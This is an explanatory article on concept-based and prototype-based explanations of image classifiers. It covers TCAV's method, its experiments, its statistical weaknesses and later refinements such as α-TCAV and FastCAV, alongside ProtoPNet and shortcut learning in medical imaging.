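# Concept-Based and Prototype-Based Explanations of Image Classifiers, and the Limits of Fixed Patches and Predefined Concepts

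## What do concept-based and prototype-based explanations try to explain?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as bird species or diseases. Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, which learn their behaviour from labelled examples. Nobody writes down the rules such a network follows or can read them off its weights, which number several million even in a modest network. Concept-based and prototype-based explanations describe a network's decisions in terms people already use. A concept-based explanation relates the decision to a property such as "striped", while a prototype-based explanation relates it to similar-looking parts of training images.

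### From pixels to class scores

Both kinds of explanation use a network's activations, the numbers that each layer produces for a given image. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a widely used network that takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Its first layer slides 64 small filters across the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by learned weights and adds up the results. Because the filters move two pixels at a time, the output is a grid of 112 × 112 positions with 64 activations at each.

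Later layers do the same thing to the output of the layers before them. The grid shrinks to 56 × 56, then 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and finally 7 × 7, while the number of activations at each position grows to 2,048. A grid with a list of numbers (a vector) at every position is called a feature map. Very roughly, each of the 2,048 numbers measures how strongly some visual pattern is present around that position, though people may not have a word for the pattern.

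The last step is short. ResNet-50 averages each of the 2,048 numbers over the 49 positions and then takes a weighted sum of the averages for each class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, write the score of class $c$ as

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$$

where $f_k(x,y)$ is activation number $k$ at grid position $(x,y)$ and $w_k^c$ is the weight that class $c$ gives to it. (They use a sum over positions where ResNet-50 uses an average, which only rescales the weights.) A standard function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities.

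Seven positions across 224 pixels makes one position for every 32 pixels, so each position can stand for a square about that wide. The word "patch" covers both the square and the grid position. The two match only loosely, because a position depends on far more of the image than its own square. Its receptive field is the set of all input pixels that can influence it. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) shows how to compute the size of this field by working backwards through the layers. If a layer's filters are $k$ wide and move in steps of $s$, then $r$ neighbouring positions in its output depend on $sr + (k - s)$ positions in its input. With two layers of filters three wide, moving one step at a time, an output position depends on three positions one layer down and five positions two layers down. If the lower layer moves in steps of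 two, it depends on seven positions two layers down instead of five. Over the whole of ResNet-50, the receptive field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image.

The pixels in that receptive field do not influence the output equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that a central pixel can reach the output by many paths through the layers and a pixel at the edge by very few. In the simplified networks they analyse, a pixel's influence decreases with distance from the centre, following a bell curve. The width of the curve grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to that number. So a position in the 7 × 7 grid mostly reflects the area around the centre of its receptive field, but in a deep network pixels from anywhere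 in the picture can have some influence.

### What a saliency map leaves out

The most common way to explain a classifier's decision is a saliency map, a heat map over the picture that marks which pixels most affected the prediction. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes the wider group, attribution methods, as ones that give importance scores to parts of the input or of the network. One of the simplest comes straight out of the formula above. Zhou and colleagues change the order of the two sums, adding up the weighted activations at each position first:

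$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

This gives 49 numbers that together make up the class score. The heat map is these numbers enlarged to the size of the image. Other methods compute how much a slight change in each pixel would change the class score.

Such a map carries information. For a photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. Not every map separates classes this well. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The dome example suggests that this problem is limited to some maps and some pictures, and that a better method might fix it.

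Rudin's more general objection is harder to answer. A heat map shows which region affected the score, but not which property of that region did. If the map is bright over a bird's head, the score may depend on the shape of the beak, the colour of the feathers, or the contrast between a dark head and a pale sky, since all of these occupy the same pixels. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025) make the same criticism in *xAI-CV*, that the map does not distinguish "bird beak" from "bright area". In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) describe a ResNet-50 that classified an astronaut standing on the Moon as a "shovel". An ordinary heat map could show which regions mattered, but their method split the evidence into two parts, which they labelled "dirt" and "ski pants". Dirt is common in photographs of shovels, and people often wear ski pants to clear snow. The labels are a human interpretation of the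 image fragments the method returned and could be wrong, but they offer a testable reason for "shovel".

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, add two practical complaints about saliency maps. Each map covers only one picture, so a user who wants to know whether ears matter for cats in general has to inspect the maps for many cat pictures. The user also cannot choose which property a map is about. They also cite experiments in which networks with random weights produced maps similar to those of trained networks, which is worrying if the maps are meant to reflect what a network learned. Researchers are still working on the gap between pixels and meaning, and Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, give it as the reason for their new method.

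### Supplying a concept, or storing examples

Kim and colleagues' solution is to let the user supply the property. In their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a person collects pictures that show a concept, such as striped objects, and the method measures how sensitive a trained network's "zebra" score is to that concept. About thirty pictures from a search engine were enough for some of their experiments. A concept here is any property people can recognise, such as a colour, a texture or a body part. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, add that many images should share the concept and that it should be relevant to the task.

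Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, change the network instead. Their ProtoPNet compares patches of a new image with prototypes, which are stored patches from training images, and computes the class scores from the similarities. A user can explain why the network classified a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow by pointing to the bird's head and to the training sparrow whose head it resembles.

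TCAV is a post hoc method, which means that it is applied to a finished model and does not change it. ProtoPNet is interpretable by construction, because the comparisons the user sees are steps in the classification. Some concept-based methods are also interpretable by construction. Concept bottleneck models, for example, first predict a set of human-labelled concepts from the image and then predict the class from those concepts alone.

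Kim and colleagues defend post hoc explanations because people who already have an accurate model may not want to spend the effort to rebuild it. Rudin thinks they should rebuild it for high-stakes decisions. Her argument is about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed. A perfectly faithful explanation would be the model itself, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong somewhere, and a user may not know where. An explanation can also match the model's output but give the wrong reasons for it. Rudin imagines a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she discusses, so a second model built to explain the first could use race, reproduce many of the predictions, and lead people to believe, falsely, that the first model used race too.

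I​t seems to me​an​ing​ful that this argument works best against explanations that consist of a second, simpler model.

TCAV measures how the original network's score responds to a concept, rather than building such a stand-in. Rudin's other criticism still applies to TCAV, that an explanation can be correct and still leave out too much to be useful.

Built-in interpretability also has limits. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, specific to its field, that make it easier for people to understand. They distinguish models that people can follow completely from those they can follow in part. People can follow ProtoPNet only in part. A user can check the arithmetic that leads from similarities to class scores, but the layers that determine which patches count as similar come from an ordinary network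 such as ResNet and are just as opaque in ProtoPNet.

### A hospital tag on an X-ray

One major reason to explain a classifier's predictions is that they can be right for a bad reason. The classifier may rely on a spurious feature, or shortcut, which predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. For example, the husky-and-wolf classifier in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

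Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied a more serious example. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model trained on both sources reached 0.931 on new images from the same two systems, but 0.815 on images from a third system in Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH patients by hospital system alone gave 0.861.

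To test whether the hospital was the problem, the team built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the two sources, Mount Sinai and NIH. When both sources had the same pneumonia rate, the model's AUC was 0.739 on images from those sources and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from those sources and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana. This is good evidence that the model exploited differences between the hospitals.

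To find out which parts of an image revealed its hospital, the team trained another network to identify the hospital, which it did almost perfectly, and drew 7 × 7 heat maps for it. Some of the maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view. People often describe this as a pneumonia model that relied on hospital markers, as Delzer and Bender (2026) do in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. The evidence is slightly weaker than that, because the maps came from the network trained to identify hospitals. The token was also not the only clue. On average, about 36 of the 49 grid positions were each enough on their own to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. Some of those positions may have picked up the token from a distance, because receptive fields reach far, but Zech and colleagues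 also suspect subtler traces of how each hospital takes and processes its images.

Ordinary testing tends to miss such shortcuts. Delzer and Bender explain that the test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same spurious correlation, so the shortcut keeps working until someone uses the model on images from another source.

### Confirming a bias and discovering one

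Suppose a radiologist has noticed the metal tokens and suspects that they affect the pneumonia score. She can collect X-rays with and without a token and measure whether the score changes. Such a test can confirm a bias that someone already suspects. Discovering an unsuspected bias requires a method that draws attention to a feature nobody has thought of.

The same study contains an example of the harder job. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency-department X-rays with no errors on the test images. The team learned only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency images were stored with inverted colours, so air appeared white. They noticed these features by looking through the images by hand. A concept test for inverted colours would have been easy to run, but nobody had a reason to run one before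 noticing the inversion.

In a prototype network, the architecture fixes the size of the image region that each prototype covers. Chen and colleagues' network reduces a 224 × 224 image to a 7 × 7 grid, and in their experiments every prototype occupies one grid position, which corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. The design permits larger prototypes, but the builder must choose the size before training. A metal token might fit in such a square quite well, but an enlarged heart, which radiologists judge against the width of the chest, does not. Inverted colours appear in every patch, but the user cannot tell from a matching pair of patches whether the colours or the anatomy produced the match.

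TCAV scores only the concepts that a person supplies, though a concept can cover the whole image or just a corner of it. Kim and colleagues accept that an interpretation of this kind "will unavoidably not cover all possible human concepts". A prototype network needs no predefined concepts and could in principle store a patch containing a metal token before anyone had considered tokens, but a person would still have to look at the patch and recognise what it showed.

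## How does TCAV measure a classifier's use of a concept?

TCAV uses a number between 0 and 1 to measure whether a concept, such as stripes, matters to a network when it recognises zebras. Kim and colleagues first turn a set of example pictures of the concept into a direction in the network's activation space, then check whether moving along that direction would raise the zebra score.

### From example pictures to a direction

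The user collects one set of pictures that show the concept, such as striped fabrics, and another set of random photographs. Neither set has to come from the network's training data, and that data doesn't need labels for stripes. The sets can be small. *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the Captum software library, uses 120 striped pictures and several random sets of 120 photographs each. The random sets must not contain any of the zebra photographs that the user wants to test later.

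The user then runs every picture through the trained network and records the activations at one chosen layer. If the layer's output is a grid, TCAV puts all the grid's numbers into one list. The last grid of ResNet-50 gives 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 numbers, so each picture becomes a point in a space with that many dimensions.

Next, the user trains a linear classifier to tell the striped pictures from the random ones. This classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. If $a$ is the list of activations, $v$ the list of weights and $b$ the constant, it labels a picture "striped" when

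$$a \cdot v + b > 0$$

The points where this sum is zero form a flat boundary between the two sets. The weights $v$ give the direction perpendicular to the boundary (its "normal"), pointing to the striped side. This direction, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector (CAV).

In a space with 100,352 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any 30 pictures from almost any other 30, whatever they show. The linear classifier therefore needs to be tested on pictures it has not trained on. Kim and colleagues did this with a held-out set a third the size of the training set. For colours, accuracy was high at every layer of the network. For objects and people it was higher in later layers, which fits the usual view that early layers respond to simple patterns and later layers combine them. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, use only CAVs whose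 linear classifier reaches at least 90% accuracy on held-out pictures.

If the linear classifier is accurate, the layer contains information about stripes, but the network may still ignore that information when it computes the zebra score. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether a network encodes a concept and whether it uses the concept for its prediction. The linear classifier's accuracy shows only whether the concept is encoded, so measuring its use requires another calculation.

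### From the direction to a score

Let $f(x)$ be the activations that image $x$ produces at the chosen layer, and let $h$ stand for everything the network does after that layer to arrive at the zebra score (before the softmax turns scores into probabilities). Kim and colleagues calculate how fast the score would change if the activations moved a tiny distance along the CAV:

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(f(x) + \epsilon v) - h(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

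Each entry of the gradient $\nabla h$ is the rate at which the class score rises as one activation rises. TCAV multiplies each entry by the matching entry of the CAV and adds the results to get $S$, which Kim and colleagues call the conceptual sensitivity. Many saliency maps also use derivatives, but with respect to single pixels instead of a concept.

Suppose that a layer has only two activations and that the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8). Its length is 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Four zebra photographs might then give these results:

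| Photograph | Gradient | Calculation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) | 0.4 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 | 1.4 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0) | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.3 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. In general, if $X_k$ is the set of images of class $k$, the score is

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

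As Schnoor and colleagues explain, a score near 1 means the concept's influence on the class is mostly positive, and a score near 0 means it is mostly negative. At 0.5, the influence has no consistent sign.

The score of 0.75 is the fraction of images with a positive sensitivity, so it does not mean that stripes supply 75% of the evidence for "zebra". It ignores how large each sensitivity is. If photograph 2 had a sensitivity of 140 instead of 1.4, the score would still be 0.75, and a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image would score 1. In Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019), Kim blurs this point for a general audience by describing the score as the amount by which the probability of a prediction increases. The TCAV paper is clearer, and mentions that a different measure could take the size of the sensitivities into account.

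The gradients in the table differ between photographs because the later layers of a network are non-linear, so the effect of one activation depends on the values of the others. ResNet-50 has no non-linear layers after its last grid. It only averages the activations and takes a weighted sum, so the gradient consists of the same weights for every image. All images then have the same sensitivity to a given CAV, and the score is exactly 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues therefore leave out layers that are followed only by linear operations.

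### Ruling out chance

Even a set of randomly chosen pictures produces a CAV with a score. To guard against meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a different set of random pictures each time. They argue that a meaningful concept should get consistent scores across runs.

They then apply a t-test, which checks whether the average of a concept's scores differs from 0.5 by more than chance variation would explain. At 0.5, a direction raises the class score as often as it lowers it. The test is two-sided, so a concept can pass with scores that are consistently high or consistently low. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter because running several tests raises the chance of a false alarm. They divide the significance threshold by two, so a threshold of 0.05, for example, would become 0.025.

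Nicolson and colleagues instead train 30 CAVs on the same concept pictures, each with different random pictures, and also train CAVs that separate one random set from another. They then compare the average scores of the two groups, with a threshold of 0.01. They therefore measure the average score for a meaningless direction rather than assuming it is 0.5, although they find that it is often very close to 0.5.

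The test removes some misleading results. At one layer, it rejected the concept "dotted", which had a high score for zebras. In every layer where CAVs passed the test, "striped" ranked as the most important of the texture concepts for zebras.

The test is fairly easy to pass, though, because with 500 runs even a small departure from 0.5 becomes statistically significant. If the scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, their average has a standard error of only about 0.009, so an average of 0.53 would pass comfortably. The size of the score therefore matters as well as whether it passed. Repeating the runs also helps because a single score can shift with the choice of random pictures, as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) explains.

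A t-test also cannot establish that a direction represents the concept in its label, so Kim and colleagues rely on two visual checks. In the first, they sort pictures by how closely their activations line up with a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, and when they sorted pictures of neckties by a CAV for "model women", the top three showed women in neckties. In the second, they adjust a random image until its activations match the CAV as strongly as possible. The CAVs for knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies produced images in which the team could recognise the concept.

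These checks are reassuring, but a person has to judge the resemblance. The pinstripes are less reassuring if, as Kim and colleagues suggest, they relate to the suits and ties a CEO may wear, because the "CEO" direction then partly represents clothing.

### Comparing related concepts

CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, tend to point in similar directions. A relative CAV can show which of them matters more. The linear classifier is trained to separate brown-haired people from black-haired people rather than from random pictures, and the resulting direction leads from black hair to brown. With more than two concepts, images of all the other concepts serve as the negative examples. For stripes, for instance, Kim and colleagues suggest using dotted and meshed textures.

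A relative CAV removes much of what the concepts have in common. Striped, dotted and meshed pictures all show textures, so comparing striped pictures with dotted and meshed ones isolates stripes better than comparing them with random photographs.

When a relative CAV compares two concepts, swapping them reverses the CAV and therefore the sign of every sensitivity. An image that counts for brown hair counts against black hair, so the two scores add up to 1 unless some images have a sensitivity of exactly zero. A relative score only compares the concepts' effects on the class score, so it cannot show that both raise it or that both lower it. Kim and colleagues use relative CAVs in many of their experiments, so a high score there often means that the concept raises the class score more than the alternatives it was compared with.

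### Zebras, dumbbells, aprons and ping-pong balls

The first experiments used two well-known image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Kim and colleagues tested colours, textures, objects, gender and race, none of which was among the networks' classes. They took the pictures from existing datasets and a search engine, and computed scores for every layer of GoogLeNet and the last three layers of Inception V3.

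Some of the results are what anyone would expect from a working classifier. Red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues give stripes a score of 0.9 for the zebra class. Missing these links would have been worrying, but finding them is weak evidence that TCAV works, because a method that merely reproduced people's expectations would find them too.

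The dumbbell experiment is more interesting because arms are not part of a dumbbell. It followed up on *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), which had gradually changed random noise into pictures that a network would classify as dumbbells. The pictures showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached, which led Mordvintsev and his colleagues to suspect that the network had never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. TCAV measured the association using only 30 pictures of each concept, and "arms" mattered more for the dumbbell class than the other concepts tested.

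The race experiment has a similar history. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) looked for biases by inspecting two groups of images from a class. The stable images kept their label even after ten small changes designed to make the network err, while the fragile ones lost it after one. For "basketball", about 78% of the stable images contained at least one Black person, but only about 20% of the fragile ones did. The training images for the class were almost balanced, with a Black person in 53% and a white person in 55%. Stock and Cisse also remark, without giving figures, that the model very often classified pictures of Asian people dressed in red as "ping-pong ball".

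Kim and colleagues tested race concepts for the ping-pong ball class and confirmed the link quantitatively. The effect grew stronger toward the last layer, whereas stripes already influenced the zebra score in earlier layers. The concept "female" was also highly relevant to the class "apron". These results are a good argument for TCAV, since neither network had labels for gender or race. But for the ping-pong ball class, Stock and Cisse mention both the people and their red clothes, and a score for race does not measure how much the clothes contributed.

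In a small additional experiment, Kim and colleagues altered a noise image and a photograph of something other than a zebra to fool a network into classifying them as zebras, with 100% and 99% confidence. The TCAV scores for these images were distributed differently from those for real zebras. The researchers suggest that unusual scores could warn of such attacks, but they do not present this as a working defence.

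### A test with an approximately known answer

Nobody knows which concepts an ordinary network uses, so it is hard to tell whether a TCAV score is right. Kim and colleagues therefore designed an experiment in which they could estimate a network's use of a concept without relying on TCAV.

Kim et al. made a dataset with three classes, zebra, cab and cucumber, and wrote a caption into each picture. In one version, the caption always named the right class. In the others, they replaced some captions with random words such as "rabbit", so that at a noise level of 30%, each picture had a 30% chance of getting a random word. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level. A network could learn to recognise a cab from the vehicle, from the word "cab", or from both.

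To estimate whether a network used the image or the caption, the team tested it on pictures without captions. They concluded that the network relied on the image if its accuracy stayed high, and on the caption if its accuracy dropped. They then compared this estimate with TCAV scores for an "image" concept and a "caption" concept. For the caption concept, they kept the captions and randomly shuffled all the other pixels.

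The TCAV score for the image concept closely followed the networks' accuracy on images without captions. For cabs, both were high in all four networks. For cucumbers, the networks sometimes relied on the caption and sometimes on the image, and both the score and the accuracy rose as the captions became noisier.

This is the best evidence in the paper that TCAV measures what it should, because the second measurement does not depend on CAVs. The paper rightly calls the truth "approximated", since a network that classifies cabs well without captions has learned to use the image but may still use the caption whenever there is one. The test was also easy, because there were only two candidate concepts, they looked nothing alike, and the team knew both in advance, having added the captions themselves. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) used more realistic material in *Testing concept-level audits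 of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. They trained 16 classifiers to detect known features of skin lesions, and their version of TCAV identified the right feature in 11.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could tell from saliency maps how much the same networks relied on the image and the caption. They recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay, and assigned each person one of the networks trained with 0% or 100% caption noise. Each participant did six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In each task, the participant saw four pictures with their maps, then rated the importance of the image and of the caption to the network on ten-point scales and their own confidence on a five-point scale.

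The maps conveyed the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In more than half of the conditions, participants either saw no significant difference between the two concepts or picked the wrong one. They rated themselves "very confident" in about the same share of right and wrong answers. Whenever one kind of map conveyed the right concept, the other kind did not.

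The result counts against these two kinds of saliency map, but it is weaker evidence about how people would do with TCAV, because no participants saw TCAV scores. Such a test was arguably hardly necessary, since people can compare the TCAV scores for "caption" and "image" directly, while with a heat map they have to estimate the comparison from patches of brightness. TCAV has this advantage because the researchers had already narrowed the question to captions and images.

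### Diabetic retinopathy

The last application was to a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. The grades ran from level 0 (no disease) to level 4 (the most severe form), and the network's accuracy was 85%, according to the slides. Doctors grade the disease by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) or scars from laser treatment. Kim and colleagues used these signs as concepts and discussed the results with a medical expert.

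At level 4, TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors associate with this level and low for a sign that they do not. The scores matched the doctors' knowledge less well at level 1, where HMA, a sign of a higher level, had a relatively high score. The network also often graded level 1 images as level 2, where HMA is more common. The expert said that she would like to tell the model to give HMA less importance at level 1.

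Kim and colleagues conclude that TCAV may help experts interpret and fix a model's errors. The example makes this plausible but does not quite establish it. A high score for HMA at level 1 means that moving toward HMA raises the *level 1* score of level 1 images. That alone would help the network grade these images correctly. HMA would explain why the network chose level 2 only if it raised the level 2 score by more, and TCAV cannot show this because it ignores the size of the effect. The team also did not change the model to see whether the errors went away. The experiment does identify a specific disagreement between a network and a doctor, in terms the doctor uses herself, and gives a reason to look into it.

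### Somebody had to think of the concept

In each of these experiments, a person thought of the concept before TCAV measured anything. Stripes were a common-sense choice, the retinopathy signs came from medical practice, and the researchers had planted the captions themselves. Even the surprising results began with a suspicion. Earlier pictures of dumbbells had suggested arms, Stock and Cisse had already noticed the ping-pong balls, and Kim and colleagues write that their findings on gender and race confirmed their suspicions.

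One of TCAV's stated goals is customisation, so that a user can test any concept, including one that nobody considered when the network was trained. Because TCAV is post hoc, a new concept requires no retraining of the network, whereas adding one to a concept bottleneck model requires changing the model. A hospital worried about a new artefact can collect a few dozen pictures of it and test whether the existing classifier is sensitive to it. Each new concept requires training one more linear classifier per layer, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) rates this computational demand as moderate.

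In the interview with Quanta Magazine, Kim adds that specialists in fields such as medicine usually have a list of concepts they care about, and would rather test their own than receive a list from a machine. She describes a doctor treating diabetic retinopathy who was excited about TCAV because she already had many hypotheses about what the model might be doing.

TCAV can't test just any concept, because the user has to be able to show it in pictures. Kim names "love" as a concept that would be very hard to test in an image classifier. A more serious limit is that the user has to think of the concept first. In Kim's example, doctors notice that a model seems to predict cancer for many images with a bluish tint, so they test "blue" and get a high score, which exposes a flaw in the model. TCAV usefully turns their impression into a measurement, but they noticed the tint by looking at the images,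 much as Zech and colleagues noticed the inverted X-rays.

When the interviewer asked what happens if people do not know what to ask, Kim said her team was already writing up a version of TCAV that discovers concepts automatically. The 2018 paper also lists this as future work. But she also said that keeping people involved was "the crux of interpretability".

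## How much does a TCAV score depend on the examples and concepts chosen?

A TCAV score depends only on the sign of each image's sensitivity to the concept, not its size. If every zebra photograph has a positive sensitivity to stripes, the score is 1, whether those sensitivities are all 0.001 or all 5. A sensitivity of zero counts the same as a negative one, so a concept with no effect on any image scores 0, the same as a concept that counts against the class in every image.

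Rahman and colleagues tested TCAV on skin-lesion classifiers. They trained one classifier on shuffled diagnoses, so it had nothing real to learn, and its output barely varied from image to image. Its largest TCAV effect was still 83% as large as that of a typical melanoma classifier. With the team's own method, which alters a concept in generated images and measures how much the output changes, the figure was 2%. It rose to 47% when they rescaled the outputs to vary equally in every classifier, so much of the contrast came from the size of the response, which TCAV ignores. With Captum's default settings, 95.8% of the TCAV scores were exactly 0 or 1, which makes it hard to rank concepts.

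A simple remedy is to average the sensitivities instead of counting the positive ones, as *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2022) does. The two sets of zebra photographs would then score 0.001 and 5. But an average has no fixed scale, so it is difficult to compare between layers or networks.

### Why more pictures may not steady the score

A CAV also depends on which random pictures the user samples. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Julia Wenkmann and Damien Garreau describe a user who gets a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and so cannot tell whether the concept matters. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the variance of a CAV and the variance of each image's sensitivity both fall in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. In their experiments, the CAVs followed this rule closely, but the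 variance of the TCAV scores often fell at first and then levelled off.

They attribute this to images whose sensitivity is close to zero, where a tiny change in the CAV flips the sign. Schnoor and colleagues put numbers on the problem in their work on α-TCAV. Suppose that an image's true sensitivity is $\mu$ and that the choice of pictures adds noise with variance $\sigma^2/N$, where N now counts all the pictures behind the CAV. The chance that the measured sensitivity is positive is

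$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a number drawn from a standard bell curve falls below $z$. The image contributes a 1 to the TCAV count with probability $p$ and a 0 otherwise, and the variance of this vote is $p(1-p)$. If $\mu/\sigma$ is 0.1, then 25 pictures give $p$ = 0.69 and a variance of 0.21, while 400 pictures give $p$ = 0.98 and a variance of 0.02. If $\mu$ is zero, $p$ is 0.5 and the variance is 1/4 however many pictures the user collects. No number between 0 and 1 can have a larger variance than that. Averaging over all the images of a class helps less than one might expect, because they share one CAV and their votes tend to go wrong together.

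The standard response is to repeat the procedure with new random pictures and average the scores. Averaging $s$ runs divides the variance by $s$, so Wenkmann and Garreau recommend several runs with a modest number of pictures in each. Schnoor and colleagues object that more runs leave fewer pictures for each one. In the example above, splitting 400 pictures into four runs of 100 lowers the expected vote from 0.98 to 0.84 and slightly raises the variance, from 0.02 to 0.03. For a neutral concept, the split reduces the variance from 0.25 to 0.06. Repeated runs therefore make the scores of neutral concepts more stable but can pull the scores of relevant ones towards 0.5.

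α-TCAV uses one CAV and replaces the yes-or-no vote with $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $S$ is the sensitivity. A sensitivity of zero now counts as 0.5, and the value rises smoothly towards 1 or falls towards 0 on either side. The number $\alpha$ sets how steep the change is, and a very large $\alpha$ brings back the old vote. Schnoor and colleagues recommend two settings:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{N}{s-1}} \qquad\qquad \alpha^\dagger = \frac{\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}$$

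With $\alpha^*$, the expected result is the same as for $s$ separate runs, but the variance is about a third lower. With $\alpha^\dagger$, the result is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the measured sensitivity and no prior reason to expect either sign. Because the noise differs between images, for a whole class each image's sensitivity is divided by its own standard deviation before $\Phi$ is applied.

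A test on bird photographs used ten attributes, ten species and 250 fresh samples of pictures in each setting. α-TCAV with $\alpha^*$ had the lowest variance and ordinary TCAV the highest, but the ranking of the concepts hardly changed.

The method recovers only some of the information lost by taking the sign. If an image's gradient were 5,000 times larger, its sensitivity and the standard deviation would both be 5,000 times larger, and the score would stay the same. The two sets of zebra photographs could therefore still tie. $\alpha^\dagger$ also doesn't settle the neutral case, because a neutral image's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its variance is 1/12, which is a third of the variance with the sign alone but still doesn't shrink as more pictures are added.

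### Fitting the direction

Kim and colleagues take the CAV from a linear classifier's weights. Delzer and Bender, drawing on work by Frederik Pahde and colleagues, point out that these weights are sensitive to noise and may align poorly with the concept.

An example with two activations shows why. Suppose stripes raise only the first activation, while brightness raises both equally. The true direction for stripes is then (1, 0). But a good classifier for stripes subtracts the second activation from the first to cancel out brightness, so its weights point along (1, −1). Suppose also that a class's score does not depend on the first activation and falls as the second rises, with a gradient of (0, −1). Its sensitivity is 0 along the true direction but 0.71 along the classifier's direction, scaled to length 1. TCAV would therefore indicate that stripes help the class, although they have no effect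 on its score.

Pahde and colleagues' pattern-based CAV avoids this by subtracting the average activations of the random pictures, $\mu_r$, from those of the concept pictures, $\mu_c$. If the two sets are equally bright on average, brightness drops out and the difference points along (1, 0). Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, subtract the average of all the pictures together instead. With equal numbers of concept and random pictures, this gives

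$$\mu_c - \frac{\mu_c + \mu_r}{2} = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_r}{2}$$

which is half the pattern-based CAV. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, showed that the two differ only in length even when the sets are unequal. For TCAV, which counts signs, FastCAV and the pattern-based CAV are the same method.

FastCAV and a linear classifier give exactly the same direction only under strong assumptions. One is that the noise is equally strong in every direction, which isn't true in the brightness example. Schmalwasser and colleagues fitted both kinds of CAV to seven networks, using 60 concept pictures and 60 random ones for each CAV. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. For ResNet-50, the similarity was 0.84, an angle of about 33 degrees, and both kinds were about equally accurate at recognising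 the concept.

The methods differed more in stability. When only the random pictures changed, two FastCAVs for ResNet-50 had an average similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.40 for two classifier CAVs. FastCAV was also about 46 times faster on average across the networks. These are good reasons to use a difference of means, which Wenkmann and Garreau also recommend for anyone who needs a stable direction.

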